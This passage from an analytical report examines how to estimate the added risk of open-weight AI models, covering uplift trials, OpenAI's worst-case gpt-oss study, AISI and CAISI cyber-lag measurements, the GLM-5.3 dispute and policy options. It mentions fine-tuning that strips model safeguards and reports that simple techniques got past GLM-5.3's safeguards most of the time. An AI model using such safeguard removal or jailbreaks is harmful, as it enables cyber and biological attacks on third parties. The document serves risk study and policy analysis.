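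Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open-weight models through several biology tests. Beam came first on questions about human pathogens, eighth on general molecular biology and eleventh on a DNA design task. Depending on the test, Beam could look like the most dangerous of the 13 models or one of the least dangerous.

Beam ranked first by answering 61% of the pathogen questions correctly, but the next four models scored between 60% and 60.7%. The test has 100 questions, so one percentage point is a single question. All 13 models scored well above the 31% reference score for human experts. Such a test can show that a new model is roughly as capable as its rivals, but a small lead is no basis for estimating additional harm.

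Reflection AI concluded that Beam added no material biological risk relative to open-weight models already available. That comparison does not measure how much risk open models as a group add beyond that of closed models.

Testing only the version of a model that its developer releases can also mislead. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A low score may reflect a refusal that someone will remove from their own copy within days.

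### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether hostile users could modify the larger model until it reached OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

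For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI made, but did not release, a version of the model that almost never refused requests. The researchers also made it as capable as they could in the two dangerous fields. They assumed an attacker with considerable expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

In one test, which asked about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than the human experts.

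The study then compared the worsened version with other models:

- **Biology, against o3:** It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two did about equally well.
- **Biology, against open models:** It was generally the most capable, but some of its leads were too small to distinguish from noise. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with web access.
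- **Cybersecurity:** It scored lower than o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, and its safety advisory group rated gpt-oss below that level too. OpenAI also compared the unmodified gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already scored as well or nearly as well. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

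This is a better test than most open models get, and its conclusion about relative capability seems fair, especially since OpenAI did not modify the open rivals. The "worst case" is less certain because it was the worst that one team achieved with limited data and fairly simple tools, and attackers will have years to improve on it.

The study also had no human participants, although OpenAI defines "High" in biology by how much a model helps novices. The laboratory trial showed that a model's answers can be a poor guide to whether novices succeed. As a result, the study probably overestimates biological risk, which is the safer error for a developer to make.

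### From a test score to harm

Even a perfect uplift study would measure only one link in a longer chain. For a biological attack, the chain looks roughly like this:

expected harm = people who want to attack × share with the skill × share who get the materials × share who evade defences × damage per attack

NTIA's *Public Safety* noted in 2024 that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part of making one. Physically producing it takes expertise and equipment. Incentives, access to materials and the law also affect how much risk an open model adds.

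Uplift studies measure the share of people who have the skills an attack requires, and hold fixed other factors, such as motive and access to equipment. Hong and colleagues gave people a fully equipped laboratory and paid them for their time. Amazon gave its participants an attacker's life story and motives to act out. An experiment has to fix these factors somehow, so it can't show how many people would want to attack anyone or whether they could buy what they needed.

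In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and a model raises the share with the necessary skill from 1% to 2%. If one in 100 skilled attackers can get the materials, and defences stop half of those, the expected number of attacks doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, an increase of 0.05. If half of the skilled attackers could get the materials, the same change in skill would add 2.5 expected attacks, 50 times as many.

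The risk may not rise in proportion to skill, since the people who gain most from a model could be the least able to overcome the other obstacles. Forecasters also seem to expect a less than proportional rise. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

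The factors that experiments and capability tests miss differ from one harm to another. For political disinformation, the important one may be distribution. For cyberattacks, it may be motive because, as NTIA pointed out, hackers whose existing tools work may not bother to learn new ones. Defenders who use the same model could also cancel out attackers' gain in skill.

Abusive imagery involves the fewest steps between a model's output and harm. Making it requires no laboratory or rare materials, and the picture is harmful as soon as it exists or once someone shares it. A test of what an image model can produce would therefore come much closer to measuring harm than any biology test does.

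### Few studies compare open models with closed ones

Most uplift studies compare having a model with having none:

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Internet, with or without a model | 0.22 points lower with a model, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | 0.88 points higher (biologists) and 0.25 (students), not significant |
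| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Internet, with or without models | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Internet, or models as well | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people | Web search or a model | Material uplift in one field of four |
| Reflection AI | 20 people | One open model or another | 0.4 and 6.6 points, not significant |

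None of these trials measured what open weights add beyond what a closed service provides. Measuring this would take at least two groups, one using a closed model with its normal safeguards and the other using an open-weight model without any. A third group with only the internet would show how much each model helped.

Such a trial would also have to be larger, because two good models will usually differ less from each other than a model differs from a search engine. If 10% of people succeeded with the closed model and 12% with the open one, the formula above gives about 3,800 people in each group. (The success rates are invented.)

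Existing studies offer some indirect evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. If they were right, a closed model in 2025 was nearly as useful to a novice as an equally capable open one would have been, so publishing the closed model's weights would have added little to this particular risk. Stronger safeguards on closed models would make the difference larger. However, participants' impressions are weak evidence, because a novice may not notice what a model has left out.

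Participants in the laboratory trial used closed models with the safety filters off, which resembles using a downloaded model of the same ability. Open models trail closed ones by months, so the trial's results may apply more to the open models that came later than to the closed services people were using at the time.

### Why image models are the hardest to test

A biologist can study a dangerous procedure with a harmless stand-in, and a security researcher can attack a simulated network, but tests for child abuse imagery have no such substitute. If a developer asks an image model for abuse material and the safeguards fail, the test creates an illegal image. Researchers outside the company face the same problem, usually with less legal support.

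The UK government has moved to create an exception that would let designated bodies, potentially including the Internet Watch Foundation, test AI models for this purpose. The measure is part of the Crime and Policing Bill, which would also ban models designed to produce abuse imagery. In *Harm without limits*, the Foundation welcomed the testing power, expected the bill to become law within weeks, and offered to help audit models before and after release.

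In the United States, prosecutors can charge someone who produces AI-made abuse imagery under federal child abuse imagery laws if it depicts a real child, or under obscenity law if AI generated the whole image. The Foundation also mentions a recent district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material. The ruling doesn't cover production, so it is of little use to someone who wants to test a model.

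A worst-case study like the one for gpt-oss would raise even greater legal problems for images, because researchers would have to deliberately build a model that is good at producing abuse material. The UK's new offence covers making, adapting or possessing such a model, so the researchers could commit a crime before generating any images. The Foundation found no US federal law that explicitly bans these models, but testing what such a model could do would still mean producing the imagery.

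Developers can lawfully check their training data for known abuse images and test whether a model refuses other prohibited requests. Neither check shows how well a modified copy of the model would perform. The evidence on open image models therefore comes mostly from material that offenders have already made.

Sexual images of adults are easier to study in principle, because volunteers can consent to appear in them. Researchers could ask people to make such images with an open model, a closed service and ordinary editing software, and record how long each took. But because the researchers would choose the tool, the experiment would not measure the substitution share. That depends on whether someone turned away by a closed service would choose to download an open model, use Photoshop or give up.

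## How the comparison shifts with each new release

An estimate of marginal risk goes out of date quickly because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. When OpenAI studied gpt-oss in 2025, it compared the model with open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek R1. A developer repeating that study now would have to compare its model with much stronger rivals, so a model that would have added a lot of risk in 2025 might add almost none now.

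A comparison between open and closed models can become outdated within weeks. In July 2026, US and UK government institutes tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But the article is mainly about GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The July result was therefore already a poor guide to what open models could do.

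### Small steps that add up

The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Each new model may add only a little risk to what already exists, but if this continues, someone could eventually release an unacceptably dangerous model even though no single step looked alarming.

Suppose developers publish ten models in a row, and each raises the risk by 5% over the one before. Every release would pass a rule that allows increases of up to 5%. The total after ten releases is:

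1.05^10 = 1.63

The risk is now 63% higher than before the first release. After another ten it would be 165% higher. (The 5% is invented.)

Experiments would probably miss the increase from a single release. If 20% of people succeed at a task with the current open model, a 5% relative increase brings the share to 21%. By the usual approximation for trial sizes, a study would need about 26,000 people in each group to detect that. Ten such increases would raise the share to about 33%, which a study could detect with only about 190 people per group. Each developer in a series could therefore compare its model with the previous one and find no significant difference, even though comparing the last model with the first would show a large one.

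*International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that acceptable increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. It also notes that some companies now describe the risk they will accept in terms of marginal risk, so the concern is more than theoretical.

Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI accept the point in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. But part of their framework has the same weakness. It calls for the most intensive testing when an open model exceeds the best closed models, and lighter measures when it is well below them. As closed models improve, an open model with a given ability will get less scrutiny each year. The framework partly makes up for this with "red lines", which are outcomes it treats as unacceptable regardless of what other models can do.

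A marginal estimate can still be right for a single decision. The tenth developer in the example can truthfully say that holding back would prevent only the last 5%. But the estimate becomes a problem when every developer follows the same rule. Similarly, if two equally dangerous models come out in the same week, each adds almost no risk given the other, even if the two together add a great deal.

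### A fixed limit on total risk

The 2025 edition proposes that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk and then judge marginal risk against it. If the limit in the example were 50% above the starting level, the first eight releases would pass and the ninth would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 55%. The ninth developer might think this unfair, since its model adds no more in percentage terms than the first one did, but any limit on the total has to stop some developer.

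A limit of this kind requires an estimate of total risk, which GovAI's researchers consider generally harder to measure than marginal risk. For sexual imagery, it would require the total number of abusive images people make, which nobody knows. A more modest option is to test every new model for several years against one fixed baseline, such as the open models of mid-2025. This would show how capabilities had changed over that time without requiring an estimate of total harm.

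The 2025 edition also notes, as a counterpoint, that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. If defences cut the risk by 5% after each release in the example, the total after ten releases would be about 2% below its starting level. In the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the outcome depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

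Defences are more likely to keep up in some fields than in others. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to all its customers. There is no equivalent fix for fake sexual imagery, because the photographs it can be made from are already online, though platforms can get faster at removing the fakes.

### Measuring risk in months

Another approach is to measure how much earlier a release makes a capability freely available. Closed models usually reach a given level first and open-weight models follow, so an equally capable open model will probably appear sooner or later. The harm that one release adds is then roughly:

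added harm = extra harm per month × months brought forward

In a hypothetical example, if free access to some hacking skill led to 20 more attacks a month, and another developer would have published an equal model five months later, the release would add 100 attacks. The number of months is a guess about what would have happened without the release. Researchers can partly check it later by seeing when another open model reaches the same level, but that model's developer may have learned from the published weights or hurried to catch up.

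Government testers measure a related quantity, the lag between closed and open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. AISI found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

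AISI tested models on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and on simulated computer networks that a model had to attack without human help. An attack on the network AISI describes in most detail takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten tries. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

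The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar result by a different method. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran GLM-5.3's predecessor on its own servers and combined the scores with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The technique estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task at the same time. On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, it amounts to:

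chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

CAISI puts all models on one scale so that it can compare them even when they weren't all given the same tests. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

| Tester and test | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
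| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The two institutes' agreement on GLM-5.2 is good evidence that it was about four months behind on short cyber tasks. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is weaker, because AISI's new result rests on two open models, and one of them doesn't fit the headline range. In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at cyber tasks even then. AISI gives its network tests less weight because there are fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly,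 because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

A month of lag can mean a small or a large gap in capability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2, an open model, came out two months later and scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. An open model can thus be only four months behind and still be much less capable. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the April jumps.

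Both institutes compared what the models could do, not what an attacker could get from them. CAISI turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the leading closed models to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. An attacker with little money may also gain from a cheap open model even if it is no more capable than a closed one. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

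### The lag for images and video

Neither institute's figures cover image or video generators, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other capabilities. Release dates are only a crude substitute for such figures. The open video model Wan came out two months after OpenAI opened Sora to the public, but that doesn't show Wan was as good as Sora.

A proper measure could have people compare pictures or videos without knowing which model made them, and then match release dates as AISI did. For sexual imagery, though, a lag in general quality could be misleading. If a closed service blocks such images, its higher quality doesn't help an abuser, so an open model may be the first to make a new kind of abusive image easy to produce, leaving no time to prepare. The Internet Watch Foundation observed that offenders began using open video models immediately, which suggests that this concern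 is realistic.

### Which baseline for GLM-5.3?

The dispute over GLM-5.3 shows how much these choices matter. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced the model and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners would get access first while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days early.

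Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. His organisation later wrote the risk management framework with Z.ai. The delay may be an important precedent, but 11 days add little preparation time to a lag of several months. Z.ai also acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release.

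Z.ai's own ExploitBench results show how the model's apparent contribution depends on the comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%:

| Compared with | Its score | GLM-5.3's difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24.4% | +30.0 points |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32.2% | +22.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 76.5% | −22.1 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 78.0% | −23.6 points |

Outside testers also found a large advance over earlier open models. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's strongest result from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*,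 2026).

Anthropic, which sells closed models, published its analysis on September 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Newsroom America's October article, *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), described this as a warning of a "major cyberattack risk".

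Anthropic's baseline is what an attacker can get from a closed model with working safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3, an open model, then came close to matching Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. By this measure, defenders had a head start of four to five months, from April to late August, and at least one open model had matched the April jump that AISI was unsure about.

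Z.ai's case concerns defenders. It argued on X that the world needs an "open shield", and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. The implied baseline is that many defenders can't get the best closed models or use them freely. Hugging Face was in that position when it investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models. The safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Strict safeguards on closed models therefore increase the benefit of an open model as well as its potential for harm.

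Other supporters of open models are mostly making a different argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more of them. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. The implied comparison is with a future in which a few companies control the technology. Someone could accept Anthropic's estimate of the cyber risk and still prefer open models for this reason. (Huang's company also sells chips to run them.)

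Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His comparison with the period before the release has the advantage of looking at attacks instead of test scores. But six weeks is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover a break-in, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private computer. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave, but it does little to rule out a slower increase.

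Anthropic's conclusion about capability seems right. GLM-5.3 was well ahead of the older open models and, unlike the best closed models, was available without dependable safeguards. It adds nothing only when compared with a leading closed model with its safeguards off, which ordinary attackers can't get. We can't determine from any of these tests how many more attacks will follow.

### The low verdict of 2024

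In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, partly because attackers already had free tools for this. Those tools are still available, but a model that can build a new exploit from start to finish does much more than the models of 2024 did.

They also expected closed models to help attackers, because developers struggle to tell attackers from defenders. That is still difficult, as Hugging Face discovered. But OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills, so the two companies no longer have to judge every request by its wording alone. This widens the gap between the help an attacker can get from a closed model and from an open one of similar ability.

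The remaining reason, that defenders have better access to their own systems, still applies and may have become stronger, given how many flaws defenders have found with AI. But fixing a flaw takes time, and many organisations are slow to install updates, so attackers may benefit first even if defenders do better in the end.

The 2024 verdict was probably right for the models and safeguards of its time, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about GLM-5.3. A verdict on GLM-5.3 will also become outdated. NTIA's conditions count only risk beyond that of models already available, so the next open model with the same hacking ability would add almost no marginal risk, even if attacks using GLM-5.3 had become common by then.

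## Combining uncertain parts into one estimate, and deciding without it

Even for one model, one year and one baseline, an estimate of marginal risk combines several quantities that nobody knows well, and multiplying them together compounds the uncertainty. Researchers can ask experts for an estimate instead, but experts on these risks disagree widely. Governments and developers therefore must decide what to do about open models without a precise figure.

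### From 1,000 reports to a range

Suppose people in one country report 1,000 AI-made sexual images in a year, each from a separate act. A researcher wants to know how many such acts open-weight models added, compared with a baseline of closed services and older software. The figures below are invented, but the width of their ranges is realistic because the evidence is so poor.

1. Victims and others report 5% to 20% of acts, so there were 5,000 to 20,000 acts.
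2. People used open-weight models for 40% to 80% of them, which makes 2,000 to 16,000.
3. Of those, 10% to 60% would not have happened otherwise. Open-weight models therefore added 200 to 9,600 acts.

The highest answer is 48 times the lowest. The reporting rate contributes a factor of four to that range, the open models' share a factor of two, and the share that would not have happened otherwise a factor of six. The range shrinks if the researcher learns one of these exactly:

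| What the researcher learns | Acts added | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 200 to 9,600 | 48 |
| Open models' share is 60% | 300 to 7,200 | 24 |
| Reporting rate is 10% | 400 to 4,800 | 12 |
| 30% would not have happened otherwise | 600 to 4,800 | 8 |

Knowing what people would have done otherwise would help most, but nobody can observe that baseline. Measuring the reporting rate is more practical. If a good victim survey narrowed the rate to between 10% and 15%, the estimate would be about 270 to 4,800, an 18-fold range. A perfect method of tracing images to models would improve the estimate less.

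### Why the midpoint misleads

The middle of the range can be calculated in several ways, and the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The midpoint between 200 and 9,600 is 4,900. Using the midpoint of each input instead (12.5%, 60% and 35%) gives 1,680. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the lowest estimate times the highest, is about 1,390. A reader who saw only "4,900" would not know that 500 was also possible.

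Reporting the two bounds is more honest, and sometimes they are enough for a decision. Suppose a rule would prevent all the added acts. Every value in the range supports the rule if preventing 100 acts is enough to justify it, and none does if it would have to prevent 20,000. A better estimate would change the decision only if the break-even point lies between 200 and 9,600.

Bounds can still be wrong if the input ranges are too narrow. In UNICEF's research, children had formally reported fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse. If the lowest plausible reporting rate in the example were 1% instead of 5%, the upper bound would rise from 9,600 to 48,000.

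### When the errors are correlated

The estimate reaches 200 or 9,600 only if all three factors are at their extremes at once. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one factor doesn't change the likely errors in the others. If we also assume that ranges spanning the same ratio are equally likely, so that the reporting rate is as likely to be between 5% and 10% as between 10% and 20%, there is a 90% chance that the answer lies between about 450 and 4,300.

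But the errors may well be related. Nobody monitors models that run on home computers, so a researcher could easily overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate the open models' share at the same time. Both mistakes make the final estimate too low. If the errors in all three factors were perfectly correlated, the range that covers nine cases in ten would widen to about 240 to 7,900.

Errors can also offset each other. People who choose open-weight models to avoid detection are probably more committed than the average user, and so more likely to find another tool if they need one. When the share of acts involving open models is high, the share of those acts that would not have happened otherwise might therefore be low. If 80% for the first share always went with 10% for the second, and 40% with 60%, the full range would be about 400 to 4,800.

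A researcher who simulates thousands of combinations has to assume how the factors are related. Treating them as independent is easiest, but it can make the result look much more precise than it is.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes expert elicitation as a set of formal methods for collecting experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities, with some measure of their uncertainty. In one method, a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again.

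*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a Delphi study with a question format meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. The same experts estimate every factor, since thinking about one helps them estimate the others. This is sensible, but it may correlate the errors, because someone who is pessimistic about AI could give high estimates for every factor.

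Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considered specialists the most valid source of estimates, but few people know both a field such as biosecurity and how AI is developing. Skilled forecasters could partly replace these specialists. Some participants also hoped that language models could play the part of experts, since the models' estimates have correlated closely with people's in recent work. But agreement with human experts is useful only if those experts are right, and different groups of experts often disagree.

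In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, Righetti (2025) estimated the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. He multiplied six factors, including how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, and how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic, and got 0.15%. He estimated that the chance would rise to 1.0% if AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks, and nobody took countermeasures. His 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than 80-fold difference.

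Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The specialists' median was 0.1% and the forecasters' was 0.6%, both fairly close to Righetti's estimate. This agreement is reassuring about his reasoning, but the reviewers had seen his report and relied on much the same thin evidence.

### A forecast of AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, put similar questions to a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

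The median expert put this at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about problems in laboratory experiments. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% with safeguards.

Forecasters considered the safeguards together. Governments would require the most capable models to stay closed, companies would protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Nobody can tell from the 0.4% how much of the reduction in risk came from keeping the weights closed. If most of it came from DNA screening, open release adds little to this risk. To isolate the effect of open release, forecasters would have to compare two scenarios with equally capable models and the same screening, one in which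 developers publish the weights and one in which they don't.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, reports that the researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. The 1.5% forecast therefore applied to a model that already existed, at least if the test measures what matters.

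In a follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with models would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Virologists' predictions were the furthest off, though only 17 virologists took part.

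Forecasters in the same survey disagreed widely. When asked about a slightly broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, they again gave a median estimate of 0.3%. But a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

After 65 of the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates moved closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of this change probably came from learning from the evidence, but people also tend to move towards a group's view whether or not it is correct. The record of actual outbreaks won't soon show whether the estimates are right, because even if the true chance were 0.3% every year, there would be a 74% probability of a century without such an outbreak.

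Researchers could use the same methods to estimate how many abusive images would exist without open models. Police investigators and people who study the forums would know more than most people about offenders' habits, and their disagreements would at least show how uncertain the answer is.

### NTIA's advice to monitor first

NTIA had to advise the president without a precise figure. It concluded in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that models were changing too fast to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits overall. It considered three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, or accepting and promoting openness.

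NTIA chose to monitor open models. According to its *Recommendations*, the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. A ban would also have made the missing evidence harder to collect, because researchers learn about open models by using them.

NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones. Each harm would have leading indicators, and each indicator would have a threshold and a set of possible responses to reaching it. Some indicators would be technical, such as how well AI agents can act on the outside world. Others would be social, such as how widely people use a system or how easily people can get the physical materials for an attack. The government would also track benefits, and would consider restrictions only when marginal risks substantially outweighed them.

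One proposed indicator was the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open ones. NTIA considered it important because restrictions work best before anyone has published a model with the capability. Researchers now measure this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. That leaves a government little time to notice a new capability, agree that it is dangerous and make a rule.

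This approach needs only an indicator that rises and falls with marginal risk, not an exact estimate of it. Test scores can serve as a rough indicator for cyberattacks and biological weapons. For sexual imagery, the obvious candidate is the number of reports, but that can change for reasons unrelated to abuse. NTIA also left the thresholds for others to set, and deciding how much harm is too much is probably the most contentious part of the plan.

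### What became of the programme

NTIA admitted in 2024 that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks. The government had little time to build that capacity under the same policy, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report (note to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In July, the new administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* encouraged open-weight models and called for leading American ones, which is closer to the third of NTIA's options.

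Parts of the monitoring work survived. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became CAISI. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but does not require them to. Testing before release matters most for open models, but The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that this voluntary scheme did not include them, although the administration might add them.

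It also became unclear how much of the government's evidence the public would see. In May, Fortune (2026) reported doubts about CAISI's funding and a warning that the administration might use evaluations as a political tool. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If those reports were correct, the ban was partial or temporary, because NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23.

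CAISI's tests cover what models can do. NTIA had also wanted information about who uses them and what happens as a result, but that work has advanced less. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

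### Who should have to prove what

If nobody can estimate the risk precisely, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove their case. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should make new rules for AI only once they understand its marginal risks compared with existing computer systems. Under this approach, as under GitHub's argument to NTIA, governments would treat an unmeasured risk the same as a small one.

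Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also proposed research on the marginal risk of each type of harm, and supported incident reporting and monitoring. Bommasani had already co-written the six-step framework for marginal risk with Kapoor. Both works reflect the concern that a ban on open weights would certainly burden many people to prevent harms whose size nobody has established.

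Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which concern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information.

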